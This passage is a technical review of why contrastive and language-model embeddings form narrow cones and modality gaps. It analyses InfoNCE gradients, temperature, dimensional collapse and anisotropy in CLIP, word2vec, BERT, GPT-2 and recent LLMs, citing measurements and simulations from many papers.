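These tests can't detect a cone, however, because they check the shape of each coordinate's distribution but not its mean. A normally distributed coordinate passes whether its mean is 0.3 or zero. The full cone would pass, and so would embeddings confined to ten slanted directions. CLIP's results are therefore compatible with the average cosines of about 0.5 that Liang and colleagues found in another version of the model.

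### How much of the cone is the modality gap?

Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean image and text embeddings. The modality gap, the distance between them, is 0.82 in trained CLIP and is related to the two cones by

½(‖x̄‖² + ‖ȳ‖²) = ‖(x̄ + ȳ)/2‖² + ‖(x̄ − ȳ)/2‖²

The left side is the mean of the two encoders' average cosines. On the right, the first term comes from the direction that images and texts share, and the second is a quarter of the squared gap. Liang and colleagues' measurements give these values:

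| | Mean of the two average cosines | Shared by images and texts | Due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Trained CLIP | 0.490 | 0.322 | 0.168 |

Trained CLIP has narrower gaps and wider cones than untrained CLIP, and almost all of the difference in average cosine comes from the gap. The component shared by all images and texts is nearly the same size in trained and untrained CLIP. This is plausible because that component adds the same amount to every similarity, which leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged.

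### The gradient with two encoders

To see why the gap can survive training, consider a batch of n images xᵢ with captions yᵢ. Let Pᵢⱼ be the softmax probability of caption j when image i is the anchor, and Rᵢⱼ the probability of image i when caption j is the anchor. A gradient step on CLIP's loss moves image i along

(1/(2nτ)) [2yᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼ − Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ yⱼ]

This is the earlier InfoNCE gradient, a pull towards the positive and a push away from the negatives, applied in both directions of the loss. The probabilities Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over the captions by construction. If the Rᵢⱼ also add up to 1 over the captions, the step becomes

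(1/(2nτ)) Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Zhang and colleagues derive this result, in which every term is a difference between two text embeddings. Suppose all the texts have the same value along some direction. Their differences have no component along it, so the gradient doesn't move any image in that direction. Likewise, the gradient doesn't move any text in that direction if all the images share a value along it. If the texts' value differs from the images' value, the difference contributes to the modality gap, and the gradient doesn't reduce it.

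Normalisation can still shrink the constant parts of an embedding indirectly, because as the varying parts grow, rescaling the embedding to length 1 makes the constant parts smaller. This effect weakens as the network gets better at matching, because the gradient becomes smaller.

The same cancellation occurs with one encoder. If all its embeddings share a value along a direction, their differences have no component along it, so only normalisation reduces the shared value. This is true even though the embeddings that minimise the loss do not form a cone.

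Zhang and colleagues tested the two-encoder result on 1,000 artificial image-text pairs in 512 dimensions. The images varied in 25 dimensions and the texts in another 230, matching the effective dimensions of untrained CLIP. In the remaining 257 dimensions, all images had one set of random constants and all texts had another. They then applied gradient descent directly to the embeddings for 200,000 steps at a temperature of 0.07. The image and text embeddings became aligned in the 255 varying dimensions, while the other 257 remained constant. The gap in those constant dimensions fell from 0.99 to 0.82, which they attribute mainly to normalisation.

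The final value equals CLIP's own gap only by coincidence, because the size of the starting gap depended on how large the researchers made the constants. The test also moved each embedding freely, whereas in a network every weight affects many embeddings at once.

### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation requires a condition that the softmax does not guarantee. Zhang and colleagues derive it from Bayes' theorem by assuming that all images and texts are equally common. But one softmax normalises the rows of the table and the other normalises the columns, so the results need not be conditional probabilities from one joint distribution.

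*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) states the condition explicitly: both softmax matrices must be doubly stochastic, meaning that every row and column adds up to 1. The three-image batch at the start of this account does not meet this condition. Each image's probabilities add up to 1, but across the three images, the probabilities for captions 1, 2 and 3 add up to 0.97, 1.48 and 0.55.

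Suppose that all the images have the value a along some direction and all the captions have the value b. If caption j receives a total probability of Sⱼ, the gradient step moves it along that direction by an amount proportional to

(1 − Sⱼ) a

Captions 2 and 3 therefore move opposite ways, so the direction is no longer constant across captions. Because the totals always average 1, these movements cancel on average, and the mean caption doesn't move at first.

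The condition holds more closely as training proceeds. When the model assigns nearly all the probability for each image to its own caption, and for each caption to its own image, both matrices are close to the identity matrix, whose rows and columns each add up to 1. In a simulation with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions, Chowers and colleagues found that the totals converged towards 1 during training.

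### From tight clusters to a constant direction

Chowers and colleagues also analyse the beginning of training, when the totals differ from 1. They assume that the images form one tight cluster and the texts another, with the distance between the clusters much larger than their widths. Their softmax uses exp(−‖x − y‖²/τ), which for unit vectors is the usual softmax with half the temperature. The total for text i is then approximately

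Sᵢ ≈ 1 + (2/τ)(x̄ − ȳ) · (yᵢ − ȳ)

A text slightly closer to the images than the other texts is an easy wrong answer for every image, so its total exceeds 1 and the gradient pushes it away. For example, with a gap of length 1 and τ = 0.1, a text 0.01 closer than average has a total of 1.2. A text farther away than the others has a total below 1, and the gradient pulls it closer. These forces bring all the texts to one position along the gap and all the images to another.

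Their second theorem shows that if both matrices remain doubly stochastic from that point on, the values along the gap stay fixed, and training aligns the images and texts only in the other directions. At the end of training, every image differs from its caption by the same vector.

In a simulation, 1,000 embeddings of each kind started in small round clusters on opposite sides of an ordinary sphere. The variance along the gap disappeared first, and then the matching embeddings lined up in the remaining directions. The loss ended close to zero with the gap still present. The clusters started with equal variance in every direction, so the result did not require prior dimensional collapse.

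They also ran the reverse test in two dimensions, with both sets varying only in one dimension and separated along the other. The two sets ended up completely aligned. Points near the middle received totals above 1 and moved away from the other set, so the values along the gap did not stay constant. Collapse beforehand is therefore not enough to preserve a gap, at least when the softmax matrices are far from doubly stochastic.

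The theorem describes real networks only roughly. Chowers and colleagues measured 50 random initialisations of CLIP and found clusters much narrower than the gap between them. But the average cosines that Liang and colleagues report for untrained CLIP imply typical distances from the mean of 0.53 for images and 0.57 for text, compared with a gap of 1.19. In some of the simulations, training also closes the gap.

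The theory predicts a gap at right angles to the directions in which embeddings vary. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in trained CLIP by averaging the difference between image and caption embeddings over groups of 100 pairs. These average differences had a length of 0.83 and nearly the same direction in every group. The cosine between the gap and the difference between two image embeddings averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Random directions in 512 dimensions would also average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.044, so this result is not strong evidence of a right angle. Image embeddings vary along the gap at least as much as along an average direction.

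### Where the lowest loss lies

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) analyse the minimum of the contrastive loss with unlimited data. They measure the modality gap as the angle between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding. They prove that if the embeddings are unrestricted, the loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption and the pairs cover the sphere evenly, which leaves neither a gap nor a cone.

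They then require each kind of embedding to form a cone, which they model with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution on the sphere. Each distribution has a centre and a fixed concentration κ > 0. For the pair at the two centres, the loss is lowest when the centres coincide. Cones alone therefore do not produce a gap at the minimum, wherever they start and however narrow they are.

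In their third theorem, images and texts lie in two different hyperplanes through the origin, each with one dimension fewer than the full space. The loss of the central pair is then lowest when the gap equals the smallest angle allowed between the hyperplanes. Yi and colleagues take this as proof that dimensional collapse causes the gap. They also found that CLIP's centred image and text embeddings had near-zero singular values and occupied different but overlapping subspaces.

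The result depends on restrictions that training does not have to satisfy. The smallest allowed angle between the hyperplanes must be greater than zero, since training could otherwise rotate them together and close the gap. Two hyperplanes in 512 dimensions also share a 510-dimensional subspace, where both centres could lie at the same point. The theorem excludes centres exactly inside this subspace, but its formula gives a lower loss close to it than at the claimed minimum.

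For example, suppose two hyperplanes in four dimensions meet at 60 degrees, with κ = 5 and τ = 0.5. If both centres start perpendicular to the shared subspace and move to within 10 degrees of the same point in it, each half of the central pair's loss falls by about 0.15. Different hyperplanes therefore lead to a gap only if something else keeps the centres away from the shared directions.

### Why training can stop short

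Yi and colleagues study the minimum of the loss, while Chowers and colleagues study where gradient descent goes from a particular starting point. They can both be right about cones, because the minimum may have no gap even though training from two separate cones stops before reaching it.

An idealised case shows how temperature affects this. Suppose that 4,096 images and captions match perfectly except along one direction, where all the images have the value 0.41 and all the captions have −0.41. This gives a gap of 0.82. The rest of each embedding is evenly distributed over the other 511 dimensions. The loss is then:

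| Temperature | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gap | 7.49 | 0.73 | practically 0 |
| Without the gap | 7.32 | 0.19 | practically 0 |

Closing the gap lowers the loss at every temperature, but at 0.01 the improvement is far too small to drive training. The constants add the same amount to every similarity, so they do not affect which caption matches best. This fits the results of *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026), which found that closing the gap helps clustering but barely affects retrieval.

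### Shifting CLIP's embeddings

If the loss were flat, moving CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other would not change it. Liang and colleagues tested this with 5,000 captioned photographs. They moved every image embedding towards the texts and every text embedding towards the images, rescaled the embeddings to length 1, and computed the contrastive loss for shifts of different sizes.

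At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. The loss had another, local minimum after the image and text embeddings had passed through each other and moved apart on the other side. Raising the temperature gradually removed the barrier between these minima, and closing the gap then lowered the loss.

CLIP's training had already adjusted these embeddings to give a low loss at temperatures close to 0.01, so it isn't surprising that disturbing them raises the loss. How the change in loss depends on temperature is more informative. If CLIP's embeddings were exactly constant along the gap, the shift would add the same amount to every similarity, and only the rescaling could change the loss. The means and gap that Liang and colleagues report imply that closing the gap shortens the embeddings enough for rescaling to increase the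 remaining differences in similarity by about 20%, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0083.

Such stretching helps pairs that the model already matches correctly but hurts those it gets wrong. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, point out that at very low temperatures, the loss for a wrongly matched pair is approximately

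(highest similarity − similarity of the correct pair) / τ

If a wrong caption's similarity to an image exceeds the correct caption's by 0.02 and the temperature τ is 0.01, the loss is about 2. Stretching the similarity differences by 20% raises the loss to about 2.4, and compressing them lowers it. A modality gap compresses them because part of each embedding's length goes to a component that is the same for every input, which leaves less length for telling inputs apart.

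A simulation by Liang and colleagues supports this explanation. They placed six image-text pairs on an ordinary sphere and arranged two of them so that each image was closer to the other's caption than to its own. The barrier appeared at low temperature and vanished when they corrected the two mismatches. Real datasets contain many near-duplicate photographs and vague captions, so some such mismatches are hard to avoid.

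### Gaps that training creates

Liang and colleagues also trained CLIP models on captioned photographs, using batches of 64 and a temperature of 0.01. When training started from ordinary random weights, the gap grew slightly, from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings as close as possible to the image embeddings, the gap started at 0.04 and increased to 0.75 during training. The initial cones therefore affect the size of the final gap, but training at this temperature can create a gap even when there is almost no gap at the start.

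They then fine-tuned the original CLIP at six temperatures between 0.01 and 1. Higher temperatures produced a smaller final gap, and at 0.1 and above the gap shrank a lot or closed. Unlike the shift experiment, fine-tuning let the whole network adapt to each temperature, so it is better evidence that temperature affects the gap.

Mager and colleagues removed the remaining differences between the two encoders. They took two small vision transformers with the same architecture and initial weights, and trained them on two augmented views of handwritten digits, letting their weights change independently. At a temperature of 0.01, the distance between the two encoders' mean embeddings grew to 0.75, and a linear classifier could tell perfectly which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and above about that temperature the classifier did no better than chance.

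So a gap requires neither different kinds of data nor different initial cones. Like CLIP, the experiment uses two independent encoders and a loss whose negatives always come from the other encoder. If one encoder shifts all its embeddings together, all the similarities for a given anchor can change by similar amounts, so the network can still match pairs correctly.

Mager and colleagues tested the role of the negatives by swapping the image and caption in some pairs of each batch, so that an anchor's candidates include embeddings from its own encoder. If images and texts were far apart, an image would be closer to unrelated images than to its own caption, and the loss would be high. Fine-tuning CLIP with the standard loss and a learned temperature gave a gap of 0.88. Swapping 1% of the pairs reduced it to 0.12, and swapping half reduced it to 0.05. The starting temperature was 0.02 with swapping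 and 0.01 without, but such a small difference is unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

### Unequal information in images and captions

Schrodi and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, that an information imbalance between images and captions causes the gap. A photograph contains far more detail than a typical caption, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs.

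Chowers and colleagues argue against it with a dataset of two images that share one caption. They conclude that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so the imbalance should not create a gap. But their derivative leaves out a factor of two. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the caption to the two images, the part of the loss that can change is

log(2 cosh((d₁ − d₂)/2))

This is lowest whenever the two distances are equal, whether both are zero or both are large. The example therefore gives no reason for a gap to open or close. It is also too small to represent the usual problem, in which the network must distinguish a vague caption from many others.

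Information imbalance may still contribute by causing wrong matches. If a caption fits several photographs in a batch, even a very good encoder cannot always rank the right one first, and at a low temperature such errors favour a compressed range of similarities, as mismatches did in Liang and colleagues' simulation. The handwritten-digit experiment shows that the two sides need not differ in information, since both encoders received views made in the same way. But its random crops, rotations and noise can make different digits hard to tell apart, so it does not rule out ambiguity as a cause.

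## Does dimensional collapse explain the cone?

Zhang and colleagues explain the cone in one short paragraph of an appendix. Written out step by step, their argument is:

1. The embeddings vary along only a few directions.
2. Along every other direction, all the embeddings have nearly the same value.
3. Those shared values are large compared with the variation.
4. Any two embeddings therefore have a lot in common, so their cosine is high.

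The paragraph does not give the size of the shared values, but the conclusion depends on it. Zhang and colleagues also predict that a stronger collapse leaves more constant directions and so produces a stronger cone. Their illustration is a three-dimensional cloud of points that becomes a cone when its vertical axis collapses.

The same picture on an ordinary unit sphere shows why the size matters. If the vertical axis collapses, every point has the same height h and lies on a circle of latitude. The mean of the circle is a vector of length h, so the average cosine is h². This is 0.81 at a height of 0.9 and zero on the equator, although one dimension is lost in both cases.

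### A formula for constant coordinates

Suppose that m coordinates have a constant value of size c in every embedding, and that the other k coordinates vary independently with mean zero and variance s². The constant coordinates add mc² to the dot product of any two embeddings, and the varying ones add zero on average. The squared length of an embedding is about mc² + ks². Hence:

average cosine ≈ mc² / (mc² + ks²)

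Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 synthetic image-text pairs provide a check. They drew both the constant and the varying values from a standard normal distribution, so c² averages 1 and s² is 1. The images had 487 constant coordinates and 25 varying ones, which gives an average cosine of 487/512, or 0.95. The texts had 282 constant and 230 varying, which gives 0.55. If the two mean vectors are perpendicular, the distance between them should be √(0.95 + 0.55), or 1.23, and Zhang and colleagues report 1.21. Over the 257 coordinates that were constant for both, the formula gives 1.00 and they report 0.99.

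The choice of a standard normal distribution for the constants was arbitrary. Other sizes give very different cones:

| Size of constants relative to variation (c/s) | Images (25 varying) | Texts (230 varying) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The images vary along 25 directions and the texts along 230 in every row, so the rank never changes, but the cone disappears when the constants are zero.

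When the constants are zero, collapse still widens the spread of the cosines. In simulations with random vectors, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* found that the standard deviation of the cosine falls roughly as one over the square root of the dimension. That is 0.044 for 512 dimensions, 0.066 for 230 and 0.2 for 25. Losing dimensions therefore makes large positive and large negative cosines more common by the same amount.

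Untrained CLIP does not fit the prediction that more constant directions make a stronger cone. Its images have about a ninth as many effective dimensions as its texts, yet Liang and colleagues measured similar average cosines, 0.72 for images and 0.67 for texts. The formula reproduces both averages only if the constants are 0.36 times the size of the variation for images and 1.29 times for texts. The number of constant directions therefore explains little here without the size of the constants.

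The constants cannot be recovered from a centred spectrum, because centring subtracts them before the spectrum is computed. Yi and colleagues also write about dimensional collapse in CLIP, but their theorem uses hyperplanes through the origin, where the constant is zero. The two papers make opposite assumptions about the constant, and the same centred spectrum is compatible with both.

### How many constant directions does a cone need?

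Counting constant coordinates is also misleading because the count depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the space so that one axis points along the constant part of the embeddings, the m constants of size c become a single constant of size c√m and m − 1 zeros, while every cosine stays the same. In the synthetic images, the 487 constants become one constant of about 22 and 486 zeros.

*Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of approximate search through embeddings, models a cone in this rotated form. Each embedding is ρu + √(1 − ρ²)r. This is the full cone with a general weight ρ in place of 0.75 and a residual r that can vary along any number of directions. Adding constant directions strengthens such a cone only if the embeddings' constant values along them are nonzero.

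The shared direction does not have to be constant either. The paper notes that real embeddings have individual weights, and extends the formula to a pair with weights ρ₁ and ρ₂:

cosine = ρ₁ρ₂ + √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) × cosine of the two residuals

Suppose half the embeddings have a weight of 0.6 along u and half have 0.9, with residuals spread evenly over the other 511 dimensions. The average weight is 0.75, so the average cosine is 0.5625, the same as for the full cone. But the variance along u, the cone's axis, is 0.0225, about 28 times the variance along any other direction, so u is the strongest direction in the spectrum.

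Liang and colleagues' measurements suggest that something similar happens in untrained CLIP. If the constant part of every embedding has squared length A, the varying part has squared length 1 − A. The cosine between two embeddings is lowest when their varying parts point in opposite directions, which gives A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. The lowest cosine among the untrained image embeddings was −0.17, so A is at most about 0.415. The average cosine was 0.72, so at least 0.3 of it would have to come from directions along which the images vary. One or two unusual photographs could produce such a low minimum, because directions counted as constant at a 99% threshold still contain some variance. Projecting the mean vector onto the directions of the spectrum would give a firmer answer.

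### Collapse without a cone

A deep random linear network without biases can show dimensional collapse without a cone. If its inputs are spread symmetrically about zero, the variance of its outputs concentrates in fewer and fewer directions as depth increases, while their average cosine stays at zero. After ten layers of 512 neurons, the magnitude of a typical cosine has grown from 0.044 to about 0.15, but the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative.

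In the extreme case of dimensional collapse, the output has rank one and all the embeddings lie on a line. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) discusses this case for linear and ReLU networks. In the linear network, an input and its negative map to opposite ends of the line, so cosines of 1 and −1 are equally common. A ReLU network cannot produce negative coordinates, so all its outputs lie at the same end and every cosine is 1. Both networks have collapsed to one dimension, but the average cosine is 0 in the linear network and 1 in the ReLU network.

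In Jing and colleagues' linear networks, training can also produce collapse without a cone. These networks have no biases, so with mean-zero inputs, the embeddings have no constant offset along the collapsed directions.

If the inputs to a linear layer without a bias vary in every direction, the output can be constant along a direction only if the weights cancel there, which makes the constant zero. This holds even if the inputs have a large mean, because the weights shrink the mean and the variation together. A nonzero constant can therefore come only from a bias, an activation function, or an input that already has a nonzero constant. CLIP's final projector is a single matrix, so any such constant in its embeddings must come from earlier layers.

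### A cone without collapse

One random ReLU layer does the reverse. For perpendicular inputs, the average cosine of its outputs is 0.318, by the cosine map. Working out the covariance matrix for Gaussian inputs and a width of 512 shows what happens to the spectrum. It is approximately

C ≈ ¼WWᵀ + 0.09I

where the rows of W have length close to 1 and I is the identity matrix. The first term is what a linear layer would produce, on a smaller scale. The second comes from the bend in the ReLU, which adds a little variance in every direction. The weakest direction therefore still has more than a quarter of the average variance, and none is constant.

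| | Average cosine | Participation ratio | Effective dimension at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random linear layer | 0 | 256 | 394 |
| One random ReLU layer | 0.32 | 333 | 493 |

Adding the ReLU creates the cone and makes the spectrum more even. Constant directions cannot explain the cone here, because it comes from the positive mean of each coordinate.

### Depth and nonlinearity as a common cause

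Collapse and the cone may occur together in real networks because the same architecture produces both. Each layer of a deep ReLU network multiplies by another random matrix, which narrows the spectrum, and applies an activation function with a positive mean, which gives the outputs a shared direction.

Zhang and colleagues' own simulation, in which the effective dimension of a random ReLU network fell with depth, fits this account. They measured only the spectrum, but the cosine map implies that the average cosine in the same network was about 0.74 after five layers and 0.87 after ten. Plotting effective dimension against average cosine would show a close relationship even if neither caused the other.

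Changing the activation function to tanh would break this relationship. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), a tanh network without biases sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs. Inputs distributed symmetrically around zero would then have an average cosine of zero at any depth, but the random matrices should still narrow the spectrum. Liang and colleagues measured cosines but not spectra when they tested activation functions, so their results do not settle whether the two effects separate in this way.

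Finding both effects in a trained model does not help to decide between the common-cause account and Zhang and colleagues' account, because both predict that the effects will occur together. GPT-2, for example, uses only about two of its 768 dimensions and has an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences, according to Parupudi. GPT-2 was trained without a contrastive loss, so the two effects can occur together without one.

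Some papers attribute the cone to the contrastive loss itself. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, write that pulling matched pairs together and pushing unmatched ones apart makes embeddings "collapse into modality-specific cones". They don't test this claim, and one of the works they cite for it studied BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, which were not trained with a contrastive loss. In CLIP, the average cosine is lower after training than before. The paper's mathematical model has no dimensional collapse either, because it represents images and texts as two Gaussian clouds with equal variance in every direction, separated by a shift.

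Manna and colleagues derive three mechanisms that can each make a direction's variance vanish. One of them, a poor match between successive layers, does not require low-rank weights in the earlier layers, and they present this as a refutation of previous work that blamed such weights. Because a narrow spectrum alone does not show why the variance vanished, it is weak evidence about where the mean came from.

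### When the cone comes first

A cone can also produce constant directions, which reverses the proposed order. In the analysis by Chowers and colleagues, the embeddings start in two tight clusters, and training then removes the variance along the line between them. The embeddings' constant value along that direction is large because the clusters were already far from the origin.

Losing that direction adds very little to the cone effect. On the unit sphere, the average cosine is 1 minus the total variance, so it can rise by at most the variance lost. In the full cone, with an average cosine of 0.5625, each direction has a variance of about 0.00086. Removing one direction could raise the average cosine to at most 0.5634.

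Something similar can happen in an untrained ReLU network. Two inputs separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of a random neuron's threshold with probability θ/180°. After about 100 layers, the cosine map gives an angle of 5°, so this probability is 3%. Nearly half the neurons in the next layer then output zero for almost every input, so their coordinates are close to constant. The narrow cone has caused a loss of dimensions, and the lost coordinates contribute nothing to the cosine because their constant value is zero.

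### The strongest version of the claim

In real networks, a direction that stops varying will usually keep some nonzero value, because most networks have biases and activation functions with a positive mean. A defender of Zhang and colleagues could point to this, but it makes the biases and activation functions the source of the shared value. Collapse could still amplify or preserve a cone that these components create.

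Dimensional collapse can amplify the cone if the mean stays the same while the total variance falls. Suppose we add a bias with a squared length of 8 to Jing and colleagues' one-layer model, whose outputs start with a variance of 1 in each of 16 directions. The average cosine is about 8/(8 + 16), or 0.33. Their loss depends only on distances between embeddings, so the bias cancels and training doesn't change it. If strong augmentation removes eight directions and the other eight stay the same, the average cosine rises to 8/(8 + 8), or 0.5. But if the variance in the surviving directions doubles, the total is still 16 and the average cosine stays at 0.33.

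The number of lost directions alone does not predict whether the cone grows. When unit-length embeddings lose variance in one direction, either the variance in other directions must increase, which leaves the average cosine unchanged, or the mean vector must get longer, which raises the average cosine.

The case for preservation is stronger, because once the softmax probabilities balance, only normalisation reduces a shared value. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the 257 constant coordinates contributed about 0.50 to the average cosine at the start. The gap that remained after training implies that they still contributed about 0.34, averaged over images and texts. The loss would have been lowest with no cone.

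The claim that holds up best under these tests is therefore conditional. If an encoder's mean vector already lies mostly along low-variance directions, dimensional collapse can help explain why contrastive training fails to remove the cone. Collapse can also strengthen the cone if the lost variance does not reappear elsewhere. Neither explains why the mean was nonzero initially.

### Measurements that could settle it

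Testing the accounts on a real model requires measuring the mean and the spectrum together, starting before the first training step. At regular intervals, one would embed a fixed set of several thousand held-out inputs, normalise the embeddings and record the squared length of the mean, the total variance and the centred spectrum. One would also need to record how much of the mean lies along the lowest-variance directions that together hold 1% of the variance. A model with two encoders needs separate measurements for images and texts.

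If collapse produces the cone, the spectrum should narrow before the mean embedding grows, and nearly all of the mean should lie along the low-variance directions. If the cone comes first, the mean should already be large when the variance along it begins to fall. If the two have a common cause, both should change with depth and activation function, but changing one while holding the cause constant should leave the other roughly unchanged.

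Dinh and Vo come close to this design in their study of language models. Every ten training steps, they compute the effective rank, along with the average, 95th percentile and standard deviation of cosines among 2,048 held-out examples. The standard deviation is particularly useful because it falls as a cone narrows but rises when embeddings centred on the origin lose dimensions. However, they do not measure where the mean lies relative to the spectrum, and their models do not use a contrastive loss.

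Timing alone would not be conclusive, because one cause can have both an early and a late effect. Experiments that change one quantity directly would be stronger evidence. Meyer and Buys did this with a penalty on the average cosine, which reduced the cone by up to 0.69 with only small changes in IsoScore. The opposite experiment is still missing. It would spread out the variance of a contrastive model during training, without acting on its mean, and test whether the average cosine falls.

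## Anisotropy in language embeddings

Researchers had been measuring cones in language embeddings for years before Liang and colleagues named the effect, mostly in models trained without a contrastive loss. The causes they proposed include word frequency, a few unusually large coordinates, attention and the optimiser, none of which requires dimensional collapse.

### Opposed cones in skip-gram

Skip-gram, one of the models in the word2vec software, learns fixed vectors for words by predicting which words occur near each one. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling, a computationally efficient way to train it. For each pair of words that occur together, training draws S random words as negatives and uses logistic regression to distinguish the real neighbour from the random ones. Every word has two vectors, a word vector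 w for when it is in the middle and a context vector c for when it is a neighbour. Users normally keep only the word vectors.

In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 400 words from four frequency bands and averaged their word vectors. All the word vectors had a large positive dot product with this mean, and the context vectors had a negative one, so the two sets pointed in roughly opposite directions. The word vectors' dot product with their mean grew as the number of negative samples increased from 1 to 15, but barely differed between random initialisations. The number of dimensions had a much smaller effect than the number of negative samples.

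Mimno and Thompson trace the opposition to the start of training. All the dot products are then close to zero, so the real neighbour attracts the word vector with weight 0.5 and each of the S negatives repels it with weight 0.5. If real and random neighbours have the same average context vector c̄, the average step is proportional to

½c̄ − (S/2)c̄ = −((S − 1)/2) c̄

With five negatives this is −2c̄, and the context vectors move by −2w̄. Any difference between w̄ and c̄ therefore grows, and any component they share shrinks.

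The opposed cones also help at the end of training. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the loss is lowest when

w · c = PMI − log S

where PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. For two unrelated words, PMI is zero and the dot product should be −log 5, or −1.6, with five negatives. Two opposed cones supply this constant for every pair at once. InfoNCE doesn't need such a constant, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves it unchanged. This explanation therefore does not carry over to CLIP, even though CLIP also has two sets of vectors and takes each item's negatives from the other set.

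### The mean of static word vectors

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined five sets of 300-dimensional English word vectors and found a nonzero mean in each. The mean's length was between 0.25 and 0.54 times the average vector length, which corresponds to an average cosine between pairs of vectors of roughly 0.06 to 0.29. Skip-gram had the highest ratio.

GloVe, which does not use negative sampling, had a ratio of 0.38. Mimno and Thompson found no common direction in their GloVe vectors when they weighted the frequency bands equally, but when they averaged over the whole vocabulary, rare words pointed towards the mean and frequent ones away from it. This difference in weighting may explain the apparent conflict between the two papers, because Mu and Viswanath's GloVe vocabulary has 2.2 million words, nearly all rare, so the rare words largely determine its mean.

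After Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean, roughly ten of the 300 directions still had much more variance than the rest. The top two depended strongly on word frequency. So in GloVe, frequency is related to both the mean and the highest-variance directions, as one would expect if it were a cause of both.

### BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, layer by layer

Later models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "dog" has different vectors in different sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random word occurrences in every layer of three such models. The models were BERT and GPT-2, which are transformers with 12 layers, and ELMo, an older recurrent network with two.

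Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average cosine similarity of about zero. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. The average also tended to rise with depth in BERT and ELMo, though it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last.

Ethayarajh used these averages as baselines. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words typically are. After subtracting the baseline, he found that occurrences of the same word became less similar in higher layers. Words in the same sentence remained more similar than random words in BERT, but not in GPT-2. So although GPT-2's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, they still vary a lot with context relative to the baseline.

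Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in adding context, or at least a by-product of it, because nearly all the later layers had a higher average cosine than the input layer. But the later layers differ from the input layer in both context and depth, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. In a random ReLU network, the average cosine rises from layer to layer without any context.

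### Rare tokens and the output softmax

A language model predicts the next token with a softmax over its vocabulary. The score for token k is h · wₖ, where h is the model's final hidden vector for the text so far and wₖ is the token's output vector. Many models also use the output vectors as input vectors, which is called weight tying. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) found that in models with weight tying, especially those trained on large datasets, most word vectors ended up in a narrow cone.

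The usual explanation, which Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, attribute partly to this work, is that training pushes rare tokens in the direction opposite to the hidden vectors. The gradient shows how. Each training step moves wₖ by an amount proportional to

(yₖ − pₖ) h

where pₖ is the probability the model gives token k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a rare token, yₖ is almost always 0, so nearly every step moves its vector a little way along −h. If the hidden vectors share a direction, all the rare tokens drift the same way. But if the hidden vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel. The mechanism can therefore pass a cone from the hidden vectors to the word vectors, but it does not explain how the hidden vectors came to share a direction.

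Recent measurements give the explanation some support. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computed the average cosine similarity of the input vectors in six language models. The three models he lists as using weight tying had values of 0.45 (SmolLM2-135M), 0.13 (Llama-3.2-1B) and 0.06 (Gemma-3-1B). Two models with separate input and output tables had values of 0.02 (Qwen3-32B) and 0.01 (DeepSeek-V3). But the tied models are also far smaller, so size could explain the difference equally well.

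Meyer and Buys compared hidden vectors for text in 30 languages across nine Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. In the last layer, languages with less web text tended to have a higher average cosine similarity. The rank correlation between average cosine similarity and the amount of web text was −0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 for Qwen3 8B and −0.25 for Gemma 3 12B. This is consistent with an effect of rarity, but Amharic did not follow the pattern. It is the only language in the set that does not use the Latin script, and it shares no word pieces with the others.

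The main weakness of the rare-token explanation is that it applies to word vectors, while the strongest cones are in hidden vectors. In the Qwen3 8B model that Meyer and Buys trained further, a penalty lowered the average cosine similarity between last-layer vectors by 0.69. Since the average over many vectors cannot be much below zero, the average must have started at about 0.69 or higher. But the input vectors of the larger Qwen3-32B have an average cosine similarity of only 0.02.

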